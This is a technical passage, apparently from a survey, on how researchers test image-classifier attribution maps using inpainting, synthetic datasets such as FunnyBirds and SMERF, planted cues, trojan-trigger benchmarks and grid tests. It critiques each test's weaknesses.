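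### From making maps to testing them

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, wanted to know what a classifier would output if it had not seen a region $r$ of a picture. Their answer is an average over everything that could have been there:

$$p(c\mid x_{\setminus r})=\mathbb{E}_{x_r\sim p(x_r\mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[p(c\mid x_r,x_{\setminus r})\big]$$

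Here $x_r$ stands for the pixels in the region and $x_{\setminus r}$ for the rest. This is the on-distribution value function from the debate about Shapley values. No one knows the true distribution of the missing pixels, so the inpainter approximates it.

In a made-up example, a tester hides the head of a goldfish. Eight times out of ten, the inpainter fills the gap with another goldfish head, and the probability of "goldfish" stays at 0.90. The other two times it paints a leaf, and the probability falls to 0.40. The average is 0.80, a drop of 0.10, but a tester who draws only one fill will record a drop of either 0 or 0.50. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) lists sampling from a generative model and averaging over the conditional distribution as separate ways to remove a feature.

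Chang and colleagues used the inpainter mainly to compute maps. Their method, FIDO, searches for a small set of pixels that preserves the prediction when the inpainter fills in the rest. They also ran an early deletion test with generated fills on 1,533 ImageNet photographs that a ResNet classified correctly. They replaced pixels in order of their scores and counted how many replacements it took to lower the network's confidence by a given share. FIDO needed the fewest when it used the same inpainter as the test. They acknowledge that this version may be better adapted to the test, but two versions that filled gaps from the surrounding pixels in other ways also beat those that used blur or noise.

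*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) showed how much an inpainter can reduce missingness bias. When LIME covered random regions in grey, a ResNet-50 labelled about 20.5% of the altered copies as one of three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood, a mushroom. When the regions were inpainted instead, the labels were spread almost evenly. Agarwal and Nguyen also slid a patch of 53 by 53 pixels over 1,000 photographs. When the patch lay outside the object's bounding box, a grey patch changed the class probability by 0.09 on average and an inpainted patch by 0.04.

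Their evidence that inpainting removes an object more completely is weaker. They filled in the whole bird in each of 1,000 photographs, and Inception v3's accuracy on them fell from 92.3% to 26.4% with blur, 13.3% with grey and 8.9% with inpainting. Random noise lowered it further, to 4.4%, even though the bird's outline remained visible, so low accuracy can result from the fill itself as well as from the loss of information about the bird.

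Realistic fills don't always improve saliency maps. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, trained a network to produce masks that explain a fixed ResNet-50. The masks' error in locating objects was 36.1% without infilling, 36.2% with blur, and 39.4% and 39.6% with two inpainters. However, this error measures whether the maps are plausible, not whether they are faithful to the classifier.

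### Painting in the second-choice class

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) uses an inpainter only for testing, and specifies what it should paint. The test, stratified inpainting, checks whether repainting the patches an explanation map ranks highest can change the network's prediction from its top-ranked class to its second-ranked class.

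1. Have Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text, draw 20 images of each class. Keep the classes for which the classifier recognises at least half of the images.
2. Choose photographs for which the classifier's second choice is one of these classes.
3. Compute the map for the first choice and reduce it to patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
4. Erase the highest-scored 10% of the patches, and let Stable Diffusion fill them in, with the name of the second class as the prompt.
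5. If the classifier now ranks the second class first, record a weight between 0 and 1. Otherwise record 0.
6. Repeat with larger shares, up to 50%, and average over the photographs. A higher score is better.

The weight checks that the new prediction comes from a sensible place. Let $M$ be the erased patches, $x'$ the filled image, and $T(x)$ the highest-scored patches in the map for the second class, taking the same share as in $M$. Then

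$$w=\frac{|T(x')\cap(T(x)\cup M)|}{|T(x')|}$$

The weight is 1 if all the patches that now support the second class were either repainted or already supported it.

Step 1 kept 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for ResNet-50 and VGG, and 704 for ViT-B/16. Cohen and colleagues also tested an AlexNet trained to distinguish cats from dogs. They compared their test with three older ones, in which any change of label counts as a success. They rescaled each test's scores to run from 0 to 1. They then measured how well the test separates real methods from a random control by taking the distance between the methods' average score and the control's.

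| Test | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Mean colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Stratified inpainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The older tests often didn't separate real maps from random ones. This was clearest when the mean colour was used as the fill on the three convolutional networks. Blur worked almost as well as inpainting on ResNet-50. On ViT-B/16, inpainting had no clear advantage over blur or the mean colour, which fits earlier evidence that transformers handle missing patches better.

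Distance from a random control is a weak standard, though, because a test that put every real method below random would also do well. The weight also lowers the control's score. If the tester draws a new random map each time, the three sets of patches in the formula are independent, and the expected weight is $1-(1-p)^2$ when a share $p$ is erased. With 10% erased, a random map scores an average of only 0.19 for a successful flip. A map that always marks the centre of the picture scores the full 1 because it never changes, even though it doesn't depend on the network either. Cohen and colleagues found that the methods' scores moved closer together when they left the weight out.

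The shape of the erased region also matters. Stable Diffusion fills isolated pixels poorly, which is why the test erases patches, and it is presumably also less likely to paint a recognisable animal into scattered patches than into one large hole. The random control and SmoothGrad both select scattered patches. The older tests ranked SmoothGrad first on the convolutional networks, while stratified inpainting favoured Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method. Cohen and colleagues suggest that scattered deletions had pushed the images out of distribution and inflated SmoothGrad's score. That is plausible, but the new test may be biased against SmoothGrad. A compact random region would be a better control for both possibilities.

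Cohen and colleagues also showed 22 people pairs of maps for cases in which their test and an older one gave different methods the higher score. Across 656 answers, the participants overwhelmingly chose the map that scored higher on the new test. They were choosing the map that best fitted the picture and its label, so the result measures plausibility. The same agreement would arise if people preferred compact maps and the inpainter also gave those maps an advantage.

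### GOAR moves the whole image

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, use a generative model for a different purpose. They object that ROAR can't tell some maps apart because it deletes each pixel completely or not at all. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second, and hardly at all in the third. One map scores the pixels (1, 2, 0) and another (2, 1, 0). The first map matches the difference between the classes, but accuracy falls only once both informative pixels are gone, and by then ROAR has deleted the same two pixels for both maps. The result also depends on the choice of coordinates. If the same data were described with a single number measured along the difference between the classes, deleting that number would remove all the information.

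GOAR therefore treats the map as a direction in the space of images. The tester subtracts the map $v$ from the image $x$, a little more each time, then adds slight noise to $x-v$. A diffusion model, which is a generative network trained to remove noise, then moves the result back towards natural images. The tester trains a new network on the altered data and counts the images it misclassifies. Once an image has been misclassified, it stays in the count, because subtracting more of the map can make the classes separable again.

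Park and colleagues used artificial data with 64 features, for which they knew the right direction, and mixed increasing amounts of noise into that direction. GOAR ranked the cleaner directions higher, while ROAR and ROAD gave the same result for all of them. On MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, GOAR separated the explanation methods, while ROAR and ROAD barely separated them and ranked them below random. Without the diffusion model, every method again did worse than random, because the retrained network learned to recognise traces of the subtracted map, which is a form of mask leakage even though no mask was used.

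The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best on every kind of data, but this result is less informative than it sounds because GOAR subtracts the map from the image. That makes sense if the map is a direction in pixel space, as a gradient is, but Integrated Gradients returns contributions to the logit, which are not directions. For example, the linear model $f=3x_1+4x_2$ has gradient (3, 4) at the point (0.8, 0.1), and a step of length 1 against it lowers the output by 5, the most that any step of that length can. Integrated Gradients with a zero reference gives (2.4, 0.4), which is exactly what each input adds to the output, yet a step of length 1 against this map lowers the output by only about 3.6. GOAR therefore favours the gradient in a linear model, much as deletion to zero favours Integrated Gradients.

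Park and colleagues concede that deleting pixels is acceptable for ranking them, which is what most users want from an attribution map. GOAR shares ROAR's main weakness because it also scores retrained networks instead of the original classifier.

### How realistic fills go wrong

An inpainter may put back the object the tester wanted to remove. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a grey patch over part of a freight car lowered the class probability from 0.832 to 0.391. When an inpainter filled the same region, it completed the car, and the probability fell less. Under Chang and colleagues' definition, a small drop is correct here, because the visible part of the car already implies the rest. But the small drop doesn't show whether the network used the hidden part. This problem is worst for small patches, since their surroundings usually determine their content.

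Realistic fills can also cause the opposite problem by adding new evidence. Blücher and colleagues point out that filling a hole with natural content biases the prediction towards whatever class the generator paints. Averaging over several fills may help, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of fills. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) notes a trade-off with mask leakage, because only a perfect inpainter could hide the mask completely, and its fill would add information about the class.

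Stratified inpainting adds evidence on purpose, which makes its result harder to interpret. Cohen and colleagues stop at 50% because beyond that point Stable Diffusion often reaches the second class by adding another object. This can also happen at 30%. The label can then flip because the deleted region had room for a convincing dog, even if the evidence for the original class was elsewhere and is still visible.

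Even with realistic fills, the ranking of explanation methods can depend on the fill. Blücher and colleagues compared a diffusion model with a fill that copies content from a random training image. When they deleted the most relevant regions first, Integrated Gradients ranked above LRP and the plain gradient with the copied content, but below both with the diffusion model. When they deleted the least relevant regions first, the change went the other way. On a standard ResNet-50, the choice of fill affected the original class's probability after random deletion more than the number or shape of the regions did.

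Generators also do poorly on some kinds of images. DeepFill-v1, the inpainter that Agarwal and Nguyen used, was trained to fill holes in scenes. When they kept only the bird and had the model fill in the background, it added feathers and beaks there. This matters for any test that deletes the least relevant pixels first, because such a test ends with little but the object. Stable Diffusion is weak on fine-grained classes, such as closely related species. The 339 ImageNet classes that Cohen and colleagues dropped for ResNet-50 may be the ones where users most need to know which details the network relied on.

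The generator may also change pixels outside the region it was asked to fill. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) measured this by comparing the pixels of 368 photographs before and after editing. The median share of the changed area that lay outside the requested region was 34.5% for one editing tool, 1.14% for a second and 0.19% for a third. In 37 photographs, more of the change was outside the region than inside. These were photo-editing tools, so a dedicated inpainter may change less outside the region. Agarwal and Nguyen avoid the problem by copying only the filled region back into the original. The published algorithm for stratified inpainting has no such step, and it enlarges each image to 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it again. Running the generator with nothing erased would show how much of the effect comes from this processing.

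Kuturin and colleagues work on classifiers that identify AI-generated pictures. A generated fill is a particularly bad choice for these classifiers because it can contain the traces they are meant to detect.

### Generated reference images and paths

Attribution methods have also begun to use generative models, for a similar reason. Integrated Gradients follows a path from a black reference image to a photograph, and the darkened copies of the photograph along this path are out-of-distribution. Several recent methods instead run a generator backwards from the photograph to find a noise image, then follow the curved path along which the generator turns that noise into the photograph. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) asked which part of this change improves the results.

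Completeness fixes the total score for a given reference image, so changing the path can only move credit between pixels. For $f=x_1x_2$, the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each input one half. A path that raises $x_1$ first gives all the credit to $x_2$, because the output stays at zero until $x_2$ starts to rise. If the inputs don't interact, the path doesn't affect the scores.

For the experiments, they used two generators, a flow-matching model called PixelDiT and a diffusion model. They tested four hypotheses:

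- A curved path is better than a straight line between the same two images.
- A photograph needs its own noise image, so exchanging these images between photographs should do harm.
- The generator is better than a single random noise image and a straight line.
- Averaging over several paths from one noise image is better than averaging over several noise images with straight paths.

They compared 15 attribution methods on nine metrics: five of faithfulness, three of localisation and one of whether the map changes with the class. They tested two networks, a ResNet-50 and a transformer called PVT-v2-B2, on ImageNet, a collection of pet pictures and a collection of flower pictures, which made six settings. The flower pictures have no outlines to check localisation against, so each comparison produced 48 statistical tests rather than 54. The table shows how many tests had each outcome.

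| Comparison | Generator | Simpler version better | No clear difference | More complex version better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight or curved path | PixelDiT | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Straight or curved path | Diffusion | 33 | 12 | 3 |
| Exchanged or own noise image | PixelDiT | 16 | 28 | 4 |
| Exchanged or own noise image | Diffusion | 17 | 28 | 3 |
| Random noise or full generator | PixelDiT | 23 | 20 | 5 |
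| Random noise or full generator | Diffusion | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| Several noise images or several paths | None | 40 | 7 | 1 |

None of the four hypotheses held up in general. The strongest evidence for generators is that PixelDiT's curved path won slightly more tests than the straight line, but six of its 13 wins came from a single metric. The best method overall, Expected Gaussian IG, needs no generator. It averages Integrated Gradients over 16 random noise images and ranked first on seven of the nine metrics. Its mean deletion area was 0.090, compared with 0.136 for the PixelDiT method and 0.264 for Integrated Gradients with a black reference.

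The comparison with the black reference is harder to interpret than the others. All the faithfulness metrics in the study fill deleted pixels with the mean colour of the training images. Random noise averages to a mid-grey close to that colour, so some of its improvement over black may come from the match between reference and fill. That match can't be the whole explanation, because a noise reference also outperformed a zero reference in IDSDS, where the fill was zero.

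Kavak and Wachinger justify filling deleted regions with the mean colour as common practice that avoids out-of-distribution artefacts, citing Hooker and colleagues among others. But Hooker and colleagues had shown that an ordinary ResNet-50 performs badly on images filled this way. Kavak and Wachinger's study is good evidence that generators add little to Integrated Gradients, at least for methods that work directly on pixels. It does not show whether a deletion test needs generators, because none of its tests used a generated fill.

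## Tests in which the right answer is known by construction

Inpainting and fine-tuning estimate what a network would do without part of a picture. Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by designing the pictures or the network themselves. They can draw a bird without a beak, choose which object determines the label, or build a network that cannot use some of its input, and then check whether a map marks the features the network must have used. They still have to assume that the network learned the intended rule and that results on an artificial task are informative about networks trained on ordinary photographs.

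### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds* (2023), Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth used computer graphics to create 50 species of bird. Each species has its own combination of parts, drawn from 4 kinds of beak, 3 of eyes, 4 of feet, 6 of wings and 9 of tail, which allows 2,592 combinations. The 50,000 training pictures vary in viewpoint, lighting and background objects. A human expert identified 97.4% of the 500 test pictures correctly.

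Some training pictures show birds with missing parts. If the remaining parts fit several species, the label gives each of those species the same probability. To delete a beak from a test picture, the tester redraws the bird without one. This leaves no hole to fill, and the network has seen such birds in training.

Hesse and colleagues scored maps on three qualities, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Correctness.** They ran a single-deletion test like the one in IDSDS, with body parts in place of square patches, and rescaled the rank correlation so that a random map gets 0.5.
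- **Completeness.** They checked whether the parts that the map marks as important are enough to keep the prediction, and whether removing them changes it. Marking parts that don't matter lowers the score.
- **Contrastivity.** They computed maps for two other species that each share two parts with the bird, and checked whether each map favours the right parts.

The table gives the average of the three scores for some of the methods.

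| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| RISE | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Integrated Gradients did best on average, but the order of the other methods depended on the network. Hesse and colleagues found that correctness was a weak point of all 24 combinations of network and method they tried. They suggest that the methods find the important areas but rank them unreliably, or that an attribution map is too simple a description of the network.

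The design of the data set may be another reason. It has only 50 species out of 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so two species seldom differ in only one part. If the species are a random selection, removing one part makes a bird match another species in only about one case in 13. In the other cases, a network that had learned the labels perfectly would still identify the species with certainty, and the order of the five logit drops could depend on minor details.

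The completeness score has a similar weakness. One of its checks compares a map with each set of parts that is sufficient to identify the species, and scores the map by its best match. If the beak and tail are one such set, a map that marks them can score well even when the network relied on the wings and feet.

### Rules about letters and boxes

A network trained to detect baseball bats may rely on the batter and the glove instead of the bat. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduces SMERF, a benchmark that tests whether saliency maps reveal such reliance. Its images are black, measure 64 by 64 pixels and contain up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4. These combine to make twelve types of image.

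Kim and colleagues define a rule by choosing the label for each type. Their two simple rules each use one object. In one, the label is 1 if the large box is present, and in the other, it depends on whether the letter is A or B. Five complex rules use several objects. One requires both boxes. In another, the label depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter if it isn't.

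Each rule was used to train a small convolutional network, which then labelled new pictures of every type almost perfectly. A map succeeds if more than half of its total attribution falls on the relevant objects.

With the simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation did not. When an irrelevant object was also visible, some of the attribution shifted to it from the relevant one. Only a version of DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image, succeeded on every type of picture for both simple rules.

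With the complex rules, every method failed on some types of picture, except for one version of LRP on the rule that requires both boxes. Integrated Gradients highlighted essentially all the objects whatever the rule was, so a user could not have used its maps to tell the rules apart. Kim and colleagues saw similar declines with AlexNet and VGG-16.

Some of these failures may come from the scoring. Suppose the small box is present and the large one is absent, so the label is 0 under the conditional rule above. Under SMERF's scoring, the correct map marks the small box. The absence of the large box matters just as much, but it has no location for a map to mark. The small box also covers only 16 of 4,096 pixels, so a coarse method such as Grad-CAM could hardly put half of its attribution there even if it had found the box.

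High accuracy on every type of picture also doesn't prove that the network follows the intended rule. For example, suppose the rule is that the label is 1 if the large box is present. The large box has 100 white pixels and the small one has 16. If the letter has fewer than 84, a network can get the right label for all twelve types of picture by counting the white pixels and answering 1 when there are at least 100. The letter contributes to that count, so a faithful map would give it some credit, which SMERF would treat as an error. There is no evidence that the networks count pixels, but checking their accuracy on each type of picture can't rule it out.

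### Cues planted in photographs

If a data set combines X-rays from a general hospital and from a cancer centre that stamps the time on its images, a network may learn to recognise the timestamp. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, planted such cues in bird photographs. They took two easily confused species and reassigned the labels at random, so the bird no longer carried any information about the label. They then altered part of every picture in one of the two new classes with a watermark, blur, noise, or a change of brightness or hue.

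A ResNet-34 trained on these pictures can only do better than chance by using the altered region. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks and kept the 70% that labelled more than 95% of the test pictures correctly. With 200 test pictures, a network that ignored the altered region would have less than one chance in $10^{40}$ of doing so well. Zhou and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, in which dogs and birds had different backgrounds and the background counted as the right answer, because they found that a network trained on it could also classify the pictures from the animals alone.

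They then measured the share of the attribution that falls in the altered region $F$:

$$\text{share}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i|s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. In unaltered pictures, $F$ is the place where the alteration would have been, because its absence is evidence for the other class. The share should be close to 100%, while a random map would get the region's share of the picture's area. None of the five methods consistently came close to 100%. The best was SHAP, a group of methods that approximate Shapley values, with an average share of 69% when the region covered 40% of the picture. Maps often detected a watermark better than the lack of one, so they may mislead people about the reasons for a negative prediction.

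In another experiment, a fraction $r$ of the labels stayed correct, so the network could also use the bird. Zhou and colleagues worked out what a fair division of the credit would be by computing Shapley values for accuracy. The altered region alone allows perfect accuracy, guessing gives one half, and the bird alone gives some accuracy $a$, which is at most $r$. The value of the region is therefore

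$$\tfrac12\big[(1-\tfrac12)+(1-a)\big]=\tfrac12(1.5-a)$$

The total credit to divide is one half, so the region's share is $1.5-a$, or at least $1.5-r$. If 80% of the labels are correct, for example, the region should get at least 70% of the credit. SHAP's attribution fell as expected for watermarks, but not for the other alterations. This failure is less serious than it seems, because SHAP divides the output for one image, not the accuracy over a whole data set.

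### Trojan triggers and the blank map

A trojan is a hidden rule that someone trains into a network, such as labelling any picture that contains a smiley face as a bullfrog. In *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted trojans in a ResNet-50 by fine-tuning it for two epochs on ImageNet, with a trigger patch of 64 by 64 pixels added to one image in 3,000. The patches changed the network's label for at least 85% of the pictures they were meant to affect, while its overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

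Casper and colleagues then used 16 attribution methods to compute maps for 100 pictures with trigger patches. The correct map is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. Each computed map had values between −1 and 1, and they scored it by its average absolute difference from the correct map. The two controls were an edge detector and a blank map of zeros. Most methods usually scored better than the edge detector, but all except occlusion almost always scored worse than the blank map.

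A little algebra shows what beating the blank map requires. If $P$ is the patch and $s_i$ the score of pixel $i$, the total differences of the two maps from the correct one satisfy

$$D_{\text{map}}-D_{\text{blank}}=\sum_{i\notin P}|s_i|-\sum_{i\in P}s_i$$

A map therefore beats a blank map only if its scores on the patch add up to more than the sum of its absolute scores everywhere else. If all the scores are positive, more than half of the attribution must fall on the patch, which is the same threshold as in SMERF.

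A blank map is a fair baseline in that it contains no information, and it is easy to beat. Casper and colleagues point out that a method can beat it by marking a single pixel of the patch and nothing else. A method that scores worse than the blank map has put more attribution in the wrong places than in the right one.

Comparison with a blank map penalizes useful maps that have a faint background. The patch covers only 8% of the picture, so a map that scores every patch pixel ten times as high as every other pixel would still lose to the blank map, although anyone looking at it would find the trigger immediately. Multiplying all of a map's scores by a small number also brings its result close to the blank map's without changing which pixels stand out. Losing to a blank map therefore shows that the attribution is spread out, but not that the map is uninformative.

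In a later version of the paper, Casper and colleagues used the correlation between each map and the correct one, which doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. This comparison excludes the blank map because correlation is undefined for a constant. Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. Five others, including the plain gradient and LIME, did modestly better than the edge detector on average. Most methods therefore appeared to beat the edge detector in the first version partly because the measure used there penalises high scores on edges outside the patch.

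For two of the four trigger patches, the map that the benchmark treats as correct is also incomplete. A green star makes the network classify a picture as "orangutan" only if the picture shows a wallet, and a strawberry makes it classify a picture as "goose" only if the picture shows a red wolf. The fine-tuning data also included these patches on other pictures with unchanged labels, so the network had to use the object as well as the patch. A faithful map would highlight both, but the benchmark counts any attribution to the wallet as an error.

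### Features that help without being related to the class

The wallet is at least related to the label. As in the toy example for ROAR, a network may also need a feature that carries no information about the class at all. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a two-variable example. Let the class $z$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, let $\eta$ be noise that is independent of it, and let

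$$x_1=z+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta$$

Knowing $x_2$ alone does not help predict the class. But the linear model $f=x_1-x_2$ removes the noise and recovers $z$ exactly. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 3, the sign of $x_1$ alone gives the right class 63% of the time, while the two features together always give it. The weight of −1 on $x_2$ is therefore correct, and it is as large in magnitude as the weight on $x_1$. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable because it suppresses noise in another feature.

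This table shows two inputs from the class $z=1$. The contributions are the scores from Input×Gradient or from Integrated Gradients with a zero reference.

| Noise | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| −3 | −2 | −3 | −2 | 3 | 1 |

In the second row, the only feature with information about the class counts against the right answer, and the unrelated feature counts in its favour. Both scores describe the model correctly.

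Wilming and colleagues also solve a more general case, in which each feature has its own noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$. The weights of the best linear classifier are

$$w_1=\alpha,\qquad w_2=-\alpha c\frac{s_1}{s_2},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(cs_1/s_2)^2}}$$

With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71, so the unrelated feature, the suppressor, has the weight slightly larger in magnitude. A deletion test also assigns it importance, since setting $w_2$ to zero raises the average squared error by $\alpha^2c^2s_1^2$, or 0.25 here, compared with 1.02 for $w_1$. The activation pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, gives the suppressor a score of zero.

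Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, brought suppressors into image classification. In a photograph, they explain, part of the background may show how bright the lighting is, and a network can use it to correct the brightness of the object. Their own pictures are 64 by 64 pixels and contain T-shaped and L-shaped figures made of four squares each. There are four tasks:

- In the linear task, a T in one corner has to be distinguished from an L in the opposite corner.
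- The multiplicative task uses the same shapes, but they scale the background instead of being added to it.
- In the third task, the shapes can appear anywhere and in any of four orientations.
- In the last task, both shapes are present, each lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.

The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or an ImageNet photograph. Smoothing makes nearby pixels similar, so pixels around a shape carry information about the noise underneath it and become suppressors. Clark and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods on a linear model, a fully connected network and a small convolutional network. They measured how far the attribution in each map would have to move to lie on the shapes.

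Most methods did worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise. In the last two tasks with smoothed noise, nearly all scored lower than a Laplace filter, a fixed formula that responds to sharp changes in brightness. The filter has an advantage there because the shapes are the sharpest things in the picture. Suppressors may not account for the whole decline, since Clark and colleagues set the strength of the shapes separately for each background. In the multiplicative task, that strength was 0.64 with independent noise and 0.04 with smoothed noise.

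Clark and colleagues count attribution to suppressors as an error because they consider a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the class. This definition comes from an earlier linear benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021). It suits a doctor, who might otherwise mistake a bright background for a sign of disease. But a map that left out $x_2$ would hide a weakness from an engineer, because the network would begin to make mistakes if a new camera changed the relation between the background and the object. XAI-TRIS therefore tests how well maps reflect the data more than how well they reflect the network. Its networks also needed only 80% accuracy, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a network may use only part of a shape.

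Suppressors also weaken the planted-cue test. To tell whether part of a photograph is unusually bright, a network may compare it with the surrounding pixels, even though those pixels reveal nothing about the label by themselves. The coin flips of Zhou and colleagues guarantee that the network uses the altered region, but it may also use other pixels, so a faithful map could have a share below 100%. This is less of a concern for watermarks, which a network can recognise without knowing the brightness of the surroundings.

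### Grids of real photographs

Grid tests use ordinary photographs and networks trained on ImageNet. The tester arranges four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid, computes an attribution map for one of the classes, and measures the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct cell. A uniform map scores 25%. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence when shown each one alone.

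Testing a map on four photographs arranged in a square has two weaknesses. If two cells show different breeds of dog, the network may use features of one dog as evidence for the other breed, and a faithful map would mark both dogs. The square is also out of distribution for a network trained on single photographs.

Rao and colleagues' DiFull version avoids both problems. They pass each photograph through the convolutional layers separately, so these layers only receive ordinary photographs. They also give each cell its own copy of the classification head. The output for one cell then can't depend on the others, so any attribution to them must be wrong. To make the test harder, they put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners.

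Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 maps per method for a VGG-11 and a ResNet-18. The plain gradient, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were almost perfect on DiFull, but this is weak evidence that their maps are good, because the construction makes the gradient for a disconnected cell zero. On the ordinary grid, the same methods put nearly as much positive attribution outside the right cell as a uniform map would. Occlusion did well on DiFull because covering a disconnected cell does not change the output. RISE did poorly on both tests because its random masks often hide pixels from several cells at once.

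Grad-CAM did well on the ordinary grid, but on DiFull it marked both photographs of the repeated class, even though the network could use only one of them. The gradient on DiFull differs between positions, but Grad-CAM averages it into one weight per feature map and applies that weight everywhere, including in the disconnected cells. This failure doesn't carry over to an ordinary ResNet, whose last layers average each feature map over all positions and combine the averages linearly. The gradient is then the same at every position, so averaging doesn't change it.

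Grad-CAM also has an easier task than the other methods because it explains only the last layers. Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient located the right cell about as well as Grad-CAM when Rao and colleagues applied them to the same layer.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) repeated the tests on more networks, including a ResNet-152, and added LRP. LRP did best, but only with carefully chosen settings. The best version passes back only positive contributions, which helps in a test that counts only positive attribution. LRP can also give different maps for two networks that compute the same function, so in principle someone could rewrite a network to make LRP assign attribution to a disconnected cell.

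In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) used 10,000 grids that together cover all the ImageNet classes. Each grid has two photographs of the target class and two of other classes. They also scored negative attribution, which should fall on the other classes. On a ResNet-50 and a VGG-11, no method did well on all their measures, and Integrated Gradients was mostly close to random. They recommend LRP and SHAP, with reservations. They note that a map with a single marked pixel in the right cell would get a perfect score, because a grid test can't check which part of a photograph the network used.

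### From artificial tasks to ImageNet networks

Integrated Gradients came first among the standard methods on the drawn birds of FunnyBirds and close to last on grids of real photographs. The drop could mean that results on artificial data don't carry over to photographs, but it could also come from how the two tests count attribution. FunnyBirds adds up positive and negative scores within each part, whereas the grid tests ignore negative scores.

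Suppose that in the correct cell of a four-cell grid, half of the pixels score 3 and half score −2, while in the other three cells half score 2.5 and half score −2.5. The correct cell has only 3/10.5, or 29%, of the positive attribution, barely more than the 25% it would get from a uniform map. If the tester first adds up the scores in each cell, the correct cell has a positive total and the others have zero, so the map gets a perfect score. Rao and colleagues found something similar when they blurred the Integrated Gradients maps of a VGG-11, which mixes positive and negative scores before the count. With strong enough blurring, the maps did better than Grad-CAM on the ordinary grid. The totals of these maps over larger regions are informative, even though their fine detail is mostly noise.

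The IDSDS ranking also adds up signed scores within regions. As in FunnyBirds, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM are the best of these methods on a ResNet-50, and taking absolute values makes Integrated Gradients perform worse. This agreement is some evidence that the results on drawn birds hold for photographs, although the same researchers designed both tests. Results carry over less reliably from one network to another. In the FunnyBirds table, Grad-CAM ranks first of the five on VGG-16 and fourth on ViT-B/16.

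Kim and colleagues consider a method's performance on SMERF a rough upper limit on how well it will do in practice. When they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst result was far below the threshold, even with the simple rules. This supports their view for cluttered pictures and complex rules. But a method can do better on photographs than on SMERF, since a dog that fills half the picture is much easier for a coarse map to locate than a box of 16 pixels.

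Tests with planted cues or trojans come closest to checking a standard network, because they use standard architectures and real photographs. They are still simpler than most real cases, since a single region determines the label, while an ordinary ImageNet network can combine evidence from many parts of the picture. A method that can't find that region is unlikely to do better when the evidence is scattered, unless it failed only because of how the test counted attribution.

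## Why maps fail on standard networks, and which networks do better

On a standard ResNet-50, no method that Hesse and colleagues tried agreed closely with the effects of deleting single patches. The best had an average rank correlation of 0.255. The test may partly explain the low correlations, since it ignores combinations of patches. But other kinds of experiment have also revealed problems with the methods, including some that don't alter the image.

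### Maps that survive the loss of the weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that explains the network should change when the weights do. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two checks based on this idea. Both change the network and leave the image intact, so no replacement pixels can distort the result.

The weight-randomisation check replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working backwards until no learned weights remain. After each step, it compares the new map with the original. The networks tested this way were Inception v3 on ImageNet and smaller networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The label-randomisation check trains a new network on shuffled labels until it fits more than 95% of them. This network can only memorise the labels, so its accuracy on new images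 is no better than guessing.

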